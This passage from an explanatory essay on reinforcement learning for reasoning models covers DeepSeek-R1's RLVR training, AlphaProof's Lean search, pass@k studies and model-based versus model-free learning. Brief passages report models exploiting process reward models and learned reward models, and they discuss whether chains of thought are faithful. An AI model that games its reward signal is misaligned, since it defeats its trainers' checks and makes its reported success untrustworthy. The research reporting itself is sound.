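OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1-preview and the full version, o1, that followed. The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about its own reasoning model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a language model that the company had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They then trained a version called R1-Zero by RLVR alone, without first tuning it on worked solutions. Each training step went as follows:

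1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its instructions told it to reason before answering, but not how to reason.
2. A program checked the answers. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases.
3. The algorithm compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the other answers to the same question, which gave the answer's advantage, A:

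A = (r − group average) / (group's standard deviation)

4. The algorithm made every token of an answer more likely if A was positive, and less likely if A was negative.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose the right answers both used an approach that the model picks 25% of the time, and the wrong ones all used another. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one adjustable preference for each approach, this update raises the probability of picking the successful approach from 25% to about 27%. About 40 such updates would raise it to 90%.

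This is a policy gradient with the group's average as its baseline. Many earlier systems trained a second network to estimate the baseline. Guo and colleagues left out this network because it would have been about as large as the model, and because it is hard to tell from a partial answer whether the finished one will be right. They also limited how much one update could change the model, and penalised it for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which they replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

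Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. If only one answer in 16 is right, for example, the division raises its advantage from 0.94 to 3.87. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division for roughly this reason.

The method doesn't identify which part of an answer made it right, so if a right answer includes a wrong turn and a correction, both become more likely. But over millions of answers, habits that appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones become more common, and checking one's work seems to be such a habit. As training went on, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often before reconsidering a step. Over 10,400 training steps, its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics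 Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

Guo and colleagues also tried two methods closer to AlphaZero's, and dropped both.

One was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scoring network's mistakes. The benefits were too small to justify the extra computing.

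The other was Monte Carlo tree search. They had the model divide its answers into steps, used a value network to guide a search for right answers, and trained both the model and the value network on what the search found. A language model chooses each token from many thousands, far more than the legal moves in a chess position. To keep the search manageable, they limited how many continuations it could try from each step, but the search then sometimes got stuck on mediocre ones. It was also difficult to train the value network well enough for the model to keep improving through search, as AlphaZero had.

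Guo and colleagues don't rule out these methods, and they accept that tree search can help a trained model that has a good value network. But their results show that a model can get very good at competition mathematics without tree search.

### AlphaProof and Lean

Tree search works much better when the steps are well defined. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in the formal language Lean. A user of Lean states a theorem and then applies tactics, small programs that each change what remains to be proved. Lean runs each tactic, shows what is left to prove, and checks the finished proof. Each step in the search is therefore a tactic, and no network has to judge whether it is valid.

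AlphaProof's network reads the current state of the proof, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proofs, the estimate covers only the part that needs the most tactics. If one part needs three more and another needs eight, the value is −8, because the estimate is expressed as a negative number. A tactic is a piece of text, so there are too many possible tactics to list. The search therefore samples some from the network, and samples more along promising paths.

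AlphaProof is model-based in the same sense as AlphaZero, but it uses Lean where AlphaZero uses the rules of chess. Its search has reversible access, meaning it can save any proof state and return to it.

AlphaProof's network first trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had stated in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. Many translations were probably inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving the resulting statements.

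For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also goes on training after it receives the problem. It generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and learns to solve those. On two sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on, the results were:

| Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 processor-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 processor-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
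| Training on variants, 50 processor-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 processor-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added about 11 percentage points. With only 300 rounds of search, the fully trained system solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems, a level that earlier, less trained versions didn't reach even with far more search.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and the combined score was one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. AlphaProof then took two to three days for each solution, whereas contestants have four and a half hours for three problems.

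### Gold medals in ordinary language

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, without Lean. The competition's coordinators graded Google's proofs, and former medallists graded OpenAI's.

*Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that reached the same standard by combining informal reasoning with a search for proofs in Lean. So by mid-2025, systems could reach gold with or without a built-in search over formal steps.

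The two larger companies disclosed little about their methods. Google said its model explores several solutions in parallel and combines them before it answers. OpenAI's researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and the use of more computation when answering. Neither company explained in detail how it rewarded proofs during training. Proofs are harder to reward than numerical answers because there is no answer key to compare them with.

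In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek did this by training a second language model to grade proofs and using the grades as rewards. On the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 candidates, has the grader examine each proof 64 times, rewrites the best ones and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It also solved five of the 2025 Olympiad problems. The system searches, because it generates and compares many whole proofs, but it doesn't build a tree of steps.

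Formal systems kept improving too. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. A third, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11, and its developers had trained the model itself to use tools.

### Is a reasoning model model-free?

Nothing in the reward stage of R1-Zero's training learns to predict the consequences of an action, but in mathematics there is hardly anything to predict. When a language model writes a token, the next state is the old text with that token added. The trainers can return to any point in a half-written answer and try a different continuation, so they already have a perfect model by the test of reversible access. DeepSeek's method makes limited use of this by generating 16 answers to each question. The language model still has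 to learn which texts lead to right answers.

The finished model also seems to search as it writes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model is asked how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items listed. The model's first calculation gave a negative number of people, so it wrote that this was impossible and started again. Its second ended with 900 = 1924, and its third gave the right answer, 73. Each attempt was a candidate line of reasoning, and the model dropped the first two when they led to impossible results.

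This model hadn't had any reinforcement learning. It must have picked up the habit in pretraining, from which RLVR could then strengthen it.

A model might still reach its answer partly by some means other than its written chain of thought. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. This often changed the final answer on some tasks and hardly ever did on others. The experiments used older models and mostly easy questions. On a problem that takes thousands of steps, a model can't do all the work in the fixed computation behind one token, so it has to rely on the text.

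Besides teaching a model to predict results, pretraining can teach it to infer which action led from one state to another, which Zhu calls inverse dynamics. For example, the history of a software project shows the code before and after each change, often with a note on the change's purpose. A model that learns to predict such records learns which edits have which effects.

Guo and colleagues say their base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because it had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Its training data also included web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, so it might have learned some of its reasoning from them. To rule this out, they applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It then scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version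 its makers had tuned in the usual way. The habits of reasoning therefore didn't have to come from another reasoning model, though they could still have come from text written by people.

Users can add more search from outside the model by sampling several answers to the same question. When R1-Zero answered each AIME question 16 times and only the most common answer counted, its score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. This is cruder than tree search, which uses the results of one branch to decide where to look next. RLVR also samples a group of answers during training, then compares them and shifts the model towards the better ones. AlphaZero likewise trains on the results of search, but its search evaluates positions along the way, while RLVR judges only complete answers.

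"Model-free" is therefore a fair description of how RLVR updates the weights, but it is a poor description of what the weights contain after pretraining, and probably also of what the model does on hard problems.

### Running the program instead of predicting it

A coding agent can often follow Brooks's principle and use the world as its own model. It edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again, so it learns the exact result, including effects nobody would have predicted. If it works on a copy, it can undo the edit and try another, as AlphaProof can with a tactic. Such an agent can manage with a much rougher world model than a programmer who has only pen and paper. But it still needs some idea of which edits are worth trying, because there are far too many to test.

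Trying things out is sometimes too slow or too dangerous. Software tests can take hours, and an agent that runs a command to find out what it does could delete a customer's data. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took so long, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's previous model.

Other researchers have trained language models to predict what programs will do. *Show Your Work* (Nye et al., 2021) found that models predicted a program's output better if they first wrote out the values of its variables line by line. Meta's researchers went further in *CWM* (2025). Before reinforcement learning, they trained their Code World Model on records of Python programs running, which showed how each line changed the variables, and on records of what happened when agents acted in software environments. They deliberately trained it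 as a world model, but with ordinary next-token prediction and no separate predictive component.

Meta's researchers reported early signs that this helps with coding. They didn't show that it is necessary, and an agent that can run its code will often have little use for a prediction of the result. Prediction also can't fully replace running code, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell for every program whether it will ever stop.

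### New abilities or better odds?

R1-Zero's scores don't show whether RLVR taught the model anything new or only made it more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, a measure known as pass@k.

Suppose a base model gets problem A right in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After RLVR it gets A right 90% of the time and never gets B right. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A at least once and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average is 96%. The trained model solves only A and gets 50%.

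Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters by DeepSeek's method and tested it on competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same pattern appeared with other models, in programming and in questions about images. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 at least once, and its RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what RLVR can achieve. But distillation, which trains a model on answers from a stronger one, raised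 the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

A model can also reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of 25 very hard questions that the base model solved in one set, 24 had at least one answer with sound reasoning. Their standard may have been lenient, though. In the answer about the town of 900 people, which they present as correct, the model added up four numbers and got 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracted 805 instead of 905, and the two mistakes cancelled out. Guessing is a smaller worry in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

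DeepSeek's own experiments suggest the same. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%.

One reply is that Yue and colleagues trained too briefly. Their 450 steps used about 460,000 answers, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. When they increased the number of answers per question from 8 to 32, the model kept more of its range but still fell behind the base model. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks. They reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it solved some problems that its starting model failed to solve in every attempt, though its range still narrowed on some mathematics tests.

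*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a different remedy. The method uses repeated attempts to find questions at or beyond the model's limit, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those questions, and only then applies reinforcement learning. This raised scores in three model families, both with one attempt and with 256. The result supports Yue and colleagues as much as it answers them, because the new ideas came from the teacher.

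A more basic objection is that better odds can amount to a new ability. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time, while the trained model gets it right 90% of the time. The trained model completes the proof in 12% of its attempts. The base model would need about 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it can't complete the proof. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually produce a solution, so they count only what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts. An untrained AlphaZero also gives every winning move some probability, but nobody would say that training only improved its odds of choosing one.

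The evidence from 2025 therefore shows that short RLVR runs on small models mostly sharpened abilities the models already had from pretraining. It doesn't show a fixed limit on what RLVR can achieve, and the distinction between sharpening old abilities and adding new ones matters less as tasks get longer.

### Results from 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, with answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43.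 But errors on that scale can't account for most of the rise.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them, so their results are still unconfirmed. A Lean proof guarantees only the formal statement, so someone still has to check that this statement matches the manuscript's.

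Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. This figure deserves some caution because it is a company's claim about its own product, and writing code is only part of building software. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. An agent can test whether its code runs, but those tests don't show whether its experiment answers the research question.

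OpenAI has published far less about how it trains and runs its latest models than DeepSeek did about R1, so outsiders can't tell how much of the models' success comes from long chains of thought, many parallel attempts, a learned grader or a proof checker. These results show that systems built around language models can do research-level mathematics, but they are much weaker evidence that such systems can do it without search.

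### What the training needs

A chess program can start learning from random moves because random games sometimes end in a win, but a language model that wrote random tokens would practically never produce a correct proof. RLVR therefore needs a model that already gets some answers right. Guo and colleagues first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no real improvement on the AIME. They succeeded with models of 32 billion and more. However, Qwen2-Math-7B, which its makers had specialised in mathematics, did improve, so a model's training data may matter as much as its size. Yue and colleagues call this prior knowledge a "double-edged sword", because it makes learning possible but also keeps the model close to familiar kinds of reasoning. Answers that stray far from familiar reasoning are usually nonsense, so training discourages them.

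The checker has to be reliable, since the model will learn whatever the checker rewards. Unlike Lean, an answer key would have given full marks to the answer with two cancelling mistakes. Tests for programs can also reject correct solutions. When OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, it found that at least 59.4% had test cases that did this, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Training on such tests would teach a model to avoid some right answers. For writing and other tasks that have no dependable check, Guo and colleagues used a learned reward only for the last few hundred steps, because the model began to exploit it.

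Research mathematics is only partly checkable. Lean can confirm a proof, but it can't be used to determine which theorems are worth proving or which new concepts would be useful. Hubert and colleagues say that moving from solving problems to building theories is particularly hard, and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI mathematical taste.

A model also needs to be allowed answers long enough to reason in. After training step 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled the length limit for R1-Zero's answers to 65,536 tokens, and both its score and the length of its answers jumped. But a higher limit helps only if the model can make use of the extra tokens, and their smaller models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

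Finally, the model has to produce some right answers to learn from them. If it solves a question 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all 16 answers in a group are wrong. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* notes that DAPO, a popular method, leaves such questions out, which saves computing but means the model never learns from the hardest ones. Guidance from a teacher helps only if the teacher can solve the problem. For a problem nobody has solved, the system has to find the first right answer itself, by making a huge number of attempts or by working up from easier variants, as AlphaProof does.

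## Learning speed and adaptation when goals or surroundings change

Ataraxos and R1-Zero could learn from millions of attempts because each one took almost no time or money. Critics of model-free learning say it needs far more experience than model-based learning, which would rule it out wherever trials are slow or expensive. They also say it adapts too slowly when an agent's goal or surroundings change.

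### Twenty switches and twenty lamps

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* that, on some problems, a model-based learner needs exponentially fewer attempts than any model-free one.

For example, an agent might have to open a safe with 20 switches, each of which can be up or down. Only one combination opens the safe. After the agent has set all the switches, a green lamp lights up beside each correct one. The attempt then ends, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the safe is open and 0 if it isn't.

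A model-based learner learns to predict the lamps. After one attempt it knows which switches were wrong, so it opens the safe on the second. A model-free learner, as Sun and colleagues define it, has access to a situation only through the numbers that a set of candidate value functions or policies assign to it. At the end of an attempt, every candidate value function assigns 0 to any shut safe, whether 19 lamps are green or none. This learner therefore gets no information from the lamps and has to try the combinations one by one. There are 1,048,576 combinations, and each extra switch doubles the number.

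The model-based learner starts with more knowledge, though. Its set of possible models must include the true one, which in this case means it already knows that each lamp depends only on its own switch. If a lamp could depend on any combination of switches, seeing the lamps once would provide very little information about which switches control it. The model-free learner only needs a set that includes the best value function or policy, which is a weaker requirement. Sun and colleagues also show that the theorem need not apply to a model-free learner with a richer set of functions, because the functions' values then provide more information about the agent's situation.

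A neural network that takes the lamps as input could escape it too. It would practise on thousands of safes with different combinations, starting with ones small enough to open by luck, and remember each attempt during the next. Policy gradients could then teach it to flip every switch whose lamp stayed dark, so that it would open an unfamiliar safe on its second attempt. Training would be slow, but the trained agent would learn quickly, like the network that mastered the two-step task.

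In problems small enough to store in a table, the gap between model-based and model-free methods almost disappears. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, report that the best known guarantee for a model-free method at the time was worse by a factor that depended on the length of an episode, but not on the number of states or actions. In 2020, Zihan Zhang, Yuan Zhou and Xiangyang Ji published a model-free algorithm that closed this gap, apart from logarithmic factors.

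### Heating a building

Tu and Recht's own results concern the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The state x is a list of n measurements, such as how far each of ten rooms is from its target temperature. The action u is a list of d controls, such as the settings of five heaters. The next state is

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

where A and B are unknown tables of numbers. In the version Tu and Recht use to compare ways of finding a policy, the penalty is the sum of the squared measurements, and the controls can cancel everything predictable about the next state.

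The model-based method sets the controls at random, estimates A and B from what happens, and calculates a policy from the estimates. The model-free method is a policy gradient. With enough runs both approach the best policy, but the policy gradient needs more runs. How many more depends on its baseline:

| Baseline | Extra runs grow in proportion to | For n = 10, d = 5, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | T²n² | 1,000,000 |
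| Exact value of each state | Tn | 1,000 |
| Exact value of each state and action | d | 5 |

T is the number of steps in a run. The formulas leave out constants, so the last column shows how the gap grows, not how large it is. Tu and Recht give the policy gradient method exact baselines, which a real learner would have to estimate. They prove that, for a family of these problems, no method can make the amount of data needed grow more slowly with n and d than the model-based method does.

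The likely reason is that a model-based learner gets more information from each step. It learns from how all ten temperatures responded to the heaters, while the policy gradient learns only from penalties summed across the rooms.

This is close to an ideal case for a model, because a linear model can describe a linear system exactly. Tu and Recht quote a rule of thumb that model-free methods learn more slowly but often end up with better policies, because lasting errors in a model limit any policy based on it. In their problem, the model's errors shrink as data accumulates. A model of a real building would keep some errors however much data it had, because of things like people opening windows.

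### Two hours of Atari

Researchers often measure learning speed on the Atari 100k benchmark, which gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games, or just under two hours of play per game. The network that made deep Q-learning famous in 2015 trained on about 38 days of play per game. A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches a human tester who had practised for about two hours.

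Model-based agents set the early records for learning speed. SimPLe (2019) learned to predict the next frames of a game and trained its policy on those predictions. EfficientZero (2021), a descendant of MuZero, was the first agent to beat the human tester on the typical game. One of its main improvements was training the model's prediction of the next internal state to match the state the network computed from the real next frame. Without this extra training target, its average score fell by more than half.

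In 2023, Max Schwarzer, Johan Obando-Ceron and colleagues introduced BBF, a Q-learning agent, in *Bigger, Better, Faster*. They used a much larger network than usual and updated it eight times for every action in the game. Training this heavily on little data can leave a network stuck with whatever it learned first, so they regularly reset part of it towards random values.

| Agent | Plans when acting? | Mean score | Median score |
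|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | No | 44% | 14% |
| MuZero | Yes | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | Yes | 194% | 109% |
| Dreamer (2025 version) | No | 125% | 49% |
| BBF | No | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Yes | 243% | 129% |

BBF has a higher mean score than the first EfficientZero, but a few games with very high scores dominate the mean, and BBF's median is lower. Still, BBF shows that an agent can learn Atari games about as fast as a person without planning. The results for MuZero and SimPLe show that having a model doesn't guarantee fast learning.

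BBF is not purely model-free, however. Its network learns to estimate values and also to predict its own internal description of the screen several steps ahead, given the actions taken. This predictor is a world model by the definition used here. Schwarzer and colleagues call BBF model-free because it uses the predictions only to improve the features from which it estimates values, and never to plan or to generate simulated experience for training. EfficientZero's extra target works similarly. On this benchmark, learning to predict seems to help whether or not the agent plans.

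### Replaying experience

Hado van Hasselt, Matteo Hessel and John Aslanides had already questioned how much of the benefit came from models in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). An agent with a replay buffer can repeat an update on any stored step. If a learned model is used only to predict the results of actions the agent actually took, it can at best reproduce the stored results, and it may get them wrong.

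The standard settings of Rainbow, an existing Q-learning agent, assumed plentiful experience. When researchers changed them to replay each experience more often, Rainbow beat the model-based agent SimPLe in most of the 26 games, although SimPLe trained on about 15 million simulated steps and Rainbow on about 3 million replayed ones. SimPLe still had the higher mean score. Much of its apparent advantage had come from comparing it with model-free agents that learned too little from each step.

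Unlike a replay buffer, a model can predict the result of an action the agent never took and look ahead from a situation the agent has only just reached. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected models to be most useful for purposes like these. A model could also work backwards and propose earlier states that might have led to the present one. If such a state is impossible, the agent has wasted an update on a situation it will never meet, whereas a mistaken forward prediction corrupts the estimated value of a real one.

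### Diamonds in Minecraft

Dreamer's best-known result is getting a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a much longer task in which a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep underground. In the 2025 *Nature* version of their paper, Hafner and colleagues reported that Dreamer was the first agent to do this from scratch, without examples of human play. It trained for 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. Strong model-free agents with the same amount of experience got as far as an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond.

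Dreamer received a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game, both of which made the task easier. When Hafner and colleagues compared training signals, they found that the network depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what it had seen, and less on predicting rewards and values. This fits the explanation suggested by the heating example, since the screen provides thousands of numbers at every step while rewards in Minecraft are rare.

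Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap described in 2025, learned a world model of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing. It then practised inside that model and never played the real game during training. In the real game it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. Model-free methods can also learn from recordings, but they can't try out new strategies without an environment to act in. Being able to practise inside a model matters most for robots and other systems whose mistakes can cause damage.

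### Rats, new rewards and blocked paths

Adaptation is separate from learning speed, because an agent that learned slowly may still adjust quickly. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats explore a maze for ten days without food at the end. When food appeared on the eleventh day, the rats almost immediately began to make as few errors as rats that had found food there every day. The value estimates of a Q-learner rewarded only with food would have stayed at zero for those ten days. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned a "cognitive map" of the maze.

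There is a simpler explanation that needs less than a map. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, a table M(s, s′) of how often an agent that starts in state s can expect to visit each state s′, with later visits counting for less. If R(s′) is the reward in each state, the value of s is

M(s, s₁) × R(s₁) + M(s, s₂) × R(s₂) + …

The agent can learn M without any rewards. When food appears in a state, the agent changes one entry in R, and the values of all the states that lead there change at once. In the earlier example, where the reward on the left dropped from 10 to 0, this agent would go right on the next trial, as the planner did.

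But if someone blocks a corridor, M is wrong for every state from which the agent used to go through it, and the agent needs new experience to correct those entries. An agent with a map would delete one connection and plan another route. Ida Momennejad, Evan Russek and colleagues tested people on both kinds of change in *The successor representation in human learning* (2017). People adapted better when rewards changed than when routes did, which suggests that they partly rely on something like M. They still adapted somewhat to new routes, so they probably combine it with planning.

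### Taxi directions without a coherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues tested transformers on blocked routes. They trained the transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The transformers never saw a map, but nearly every turn they proposed was legal, and they nearly always reached the destination.

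Vafa and colleagues then checked whether its answers fitted any possible street map. If two routes reach the same junction on the way to the same destination, the same turns should be possible from there. A network trained on the shortest routes passed this test only about a tenth of the time. The map the researchers reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

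The flaws showed when the network had to leave its chosen route. The researchers replaced a small share of its turns with other legal ones, as if a road had been closed. Replacing 1% of turns cut its success rate from about 99% to about two thirds, and replacing 10% made it fail on most journeys. So the network didn't need a coherent map to perform almost perfectly on ordinary journeys, but its success didn't extend to the other goals that the theorem on many goals would include.

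A network trained on random wanderings through the city had a far more accurate implied map and coped well with detours. Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, but random wandering, like that of Tolman's rats, includes many wrong turns. This network also had far more training data, so the wandering may not explain the whole difference.

These networks learned to continue lists of directions, with no reward and no chance to write out their reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary success doesn't imply a world model, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning would produce. Training that included closed roads would probably have improved the first network's map, or at least its reactions to detours.

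### Working out the rules of an unknown game

ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation more directly. The ARC Prize Foundation had people design 135 small puzzle games for the benchmark. A player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels of a game build on earlier ones. An AI's score depends on which levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. People can solve all the games, but the best AI score in March 2026 was 0.5%.

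ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by two language models that scored below half a percent. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how the game used it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 saw by its fourth step that one action turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these into a plan to turn the container and then dip it to copy the target pattern.

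Success could be misleading too. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. The reward for completing the first level had seemed to confirm this false model, which is a risk for any agent that judges its model only by results.

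Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the previous record as 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Anthropic's model on 24 July. While playing, Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

Five days later, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The settings let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and compress the record when it grew too long. With them, it solved all six levels of the painting game, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder reports an overall score of 38.3%, which isn't strictly comparable with Opus 5's because OpenAI didn't use the official test set-up.

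### What GPT-6 Astra remembers

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. Its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, lets every model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different settings of how much the model reasons:

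| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning generally helps with the Standard harness, perhaps because the model can work out again what it failed to write down, but it makes almost no difference with the other harness. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn the games was therefore a failure to retain what it had learned.

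Newer models have caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are much closer to Astra's score with the Provider Adapter than to its 62.7%, so the models probably had similar help with memory. But Meta's Muse Spark Open scored only 0.42% in October, although it solved 89% of ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few solved examples.

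Astra's notes from the Standard harness look like a world model and a plan. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction it faced (west) and its empty inventory. Another listed changes to two mechanisms in the order Astra intended to make them. Changing a coordinate in the notes would show whether Astra's next move depended on the notes.

A third set-up, PRO-LONG, provides stronger evidence. In it, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle fighting, predict the guards' patrols and compare the predictions with what happened. It had no built-in simulator for the game, but it wrote one, checked it and searched with it, so its planning took place in readable code. In other games, it wrote search algorithms and planners.

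None of this required Astra's weights to change during a game. Its knowledge of the new rules was in its notes, retained reasoning or programs. Zhu notes more generally that an agent in an unknown environment can use its history to identify how the environment works, even when it can see the whole current state.

Astra also adapted very quickly. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. If Astra learned by a model-free method, this is strong evidence against the claim that systems trained that way must adapt slowly. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, or how much it had practised on similar puzzles.

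The count also leaves out everything Astra learned before the game began. People bring a lot of knowledge to a new game too. Rachit Dubey, Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues showed in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) that people needed about two minutes to finish a simple game, but more than twenty when its ladders, keys and enemies looked unfamiliar. Astra's training must have involved far more text than anyone could read, so its efficiency within a game is weak evidence of how efficiently it learned overall.

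The games are also unusually easy to model once a player has the right idea. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one well-chosen experiment can establish a rule. A company that cuts its prices and sees sales rise can't tell from one attempt whether the price, the season or a rival's mistake caused the increase. It would have to repeat the experiment many times, while customers and rivals changed their behaviour in response.

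## Does planning carry an agent further from its trained behaviour?

Planning helps an agent cope with situations its training didn't cover, but it also makes the agent's behaviour there harder to predict from its training. The LessWrong debate that included the frog comparison was about how large this effect is. Belrose and Pope thought people could predict an AI's goals mainly from the behaviour in its training data, while the commenter thought that enough planning could lead to something quite different.

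### The hospital planner

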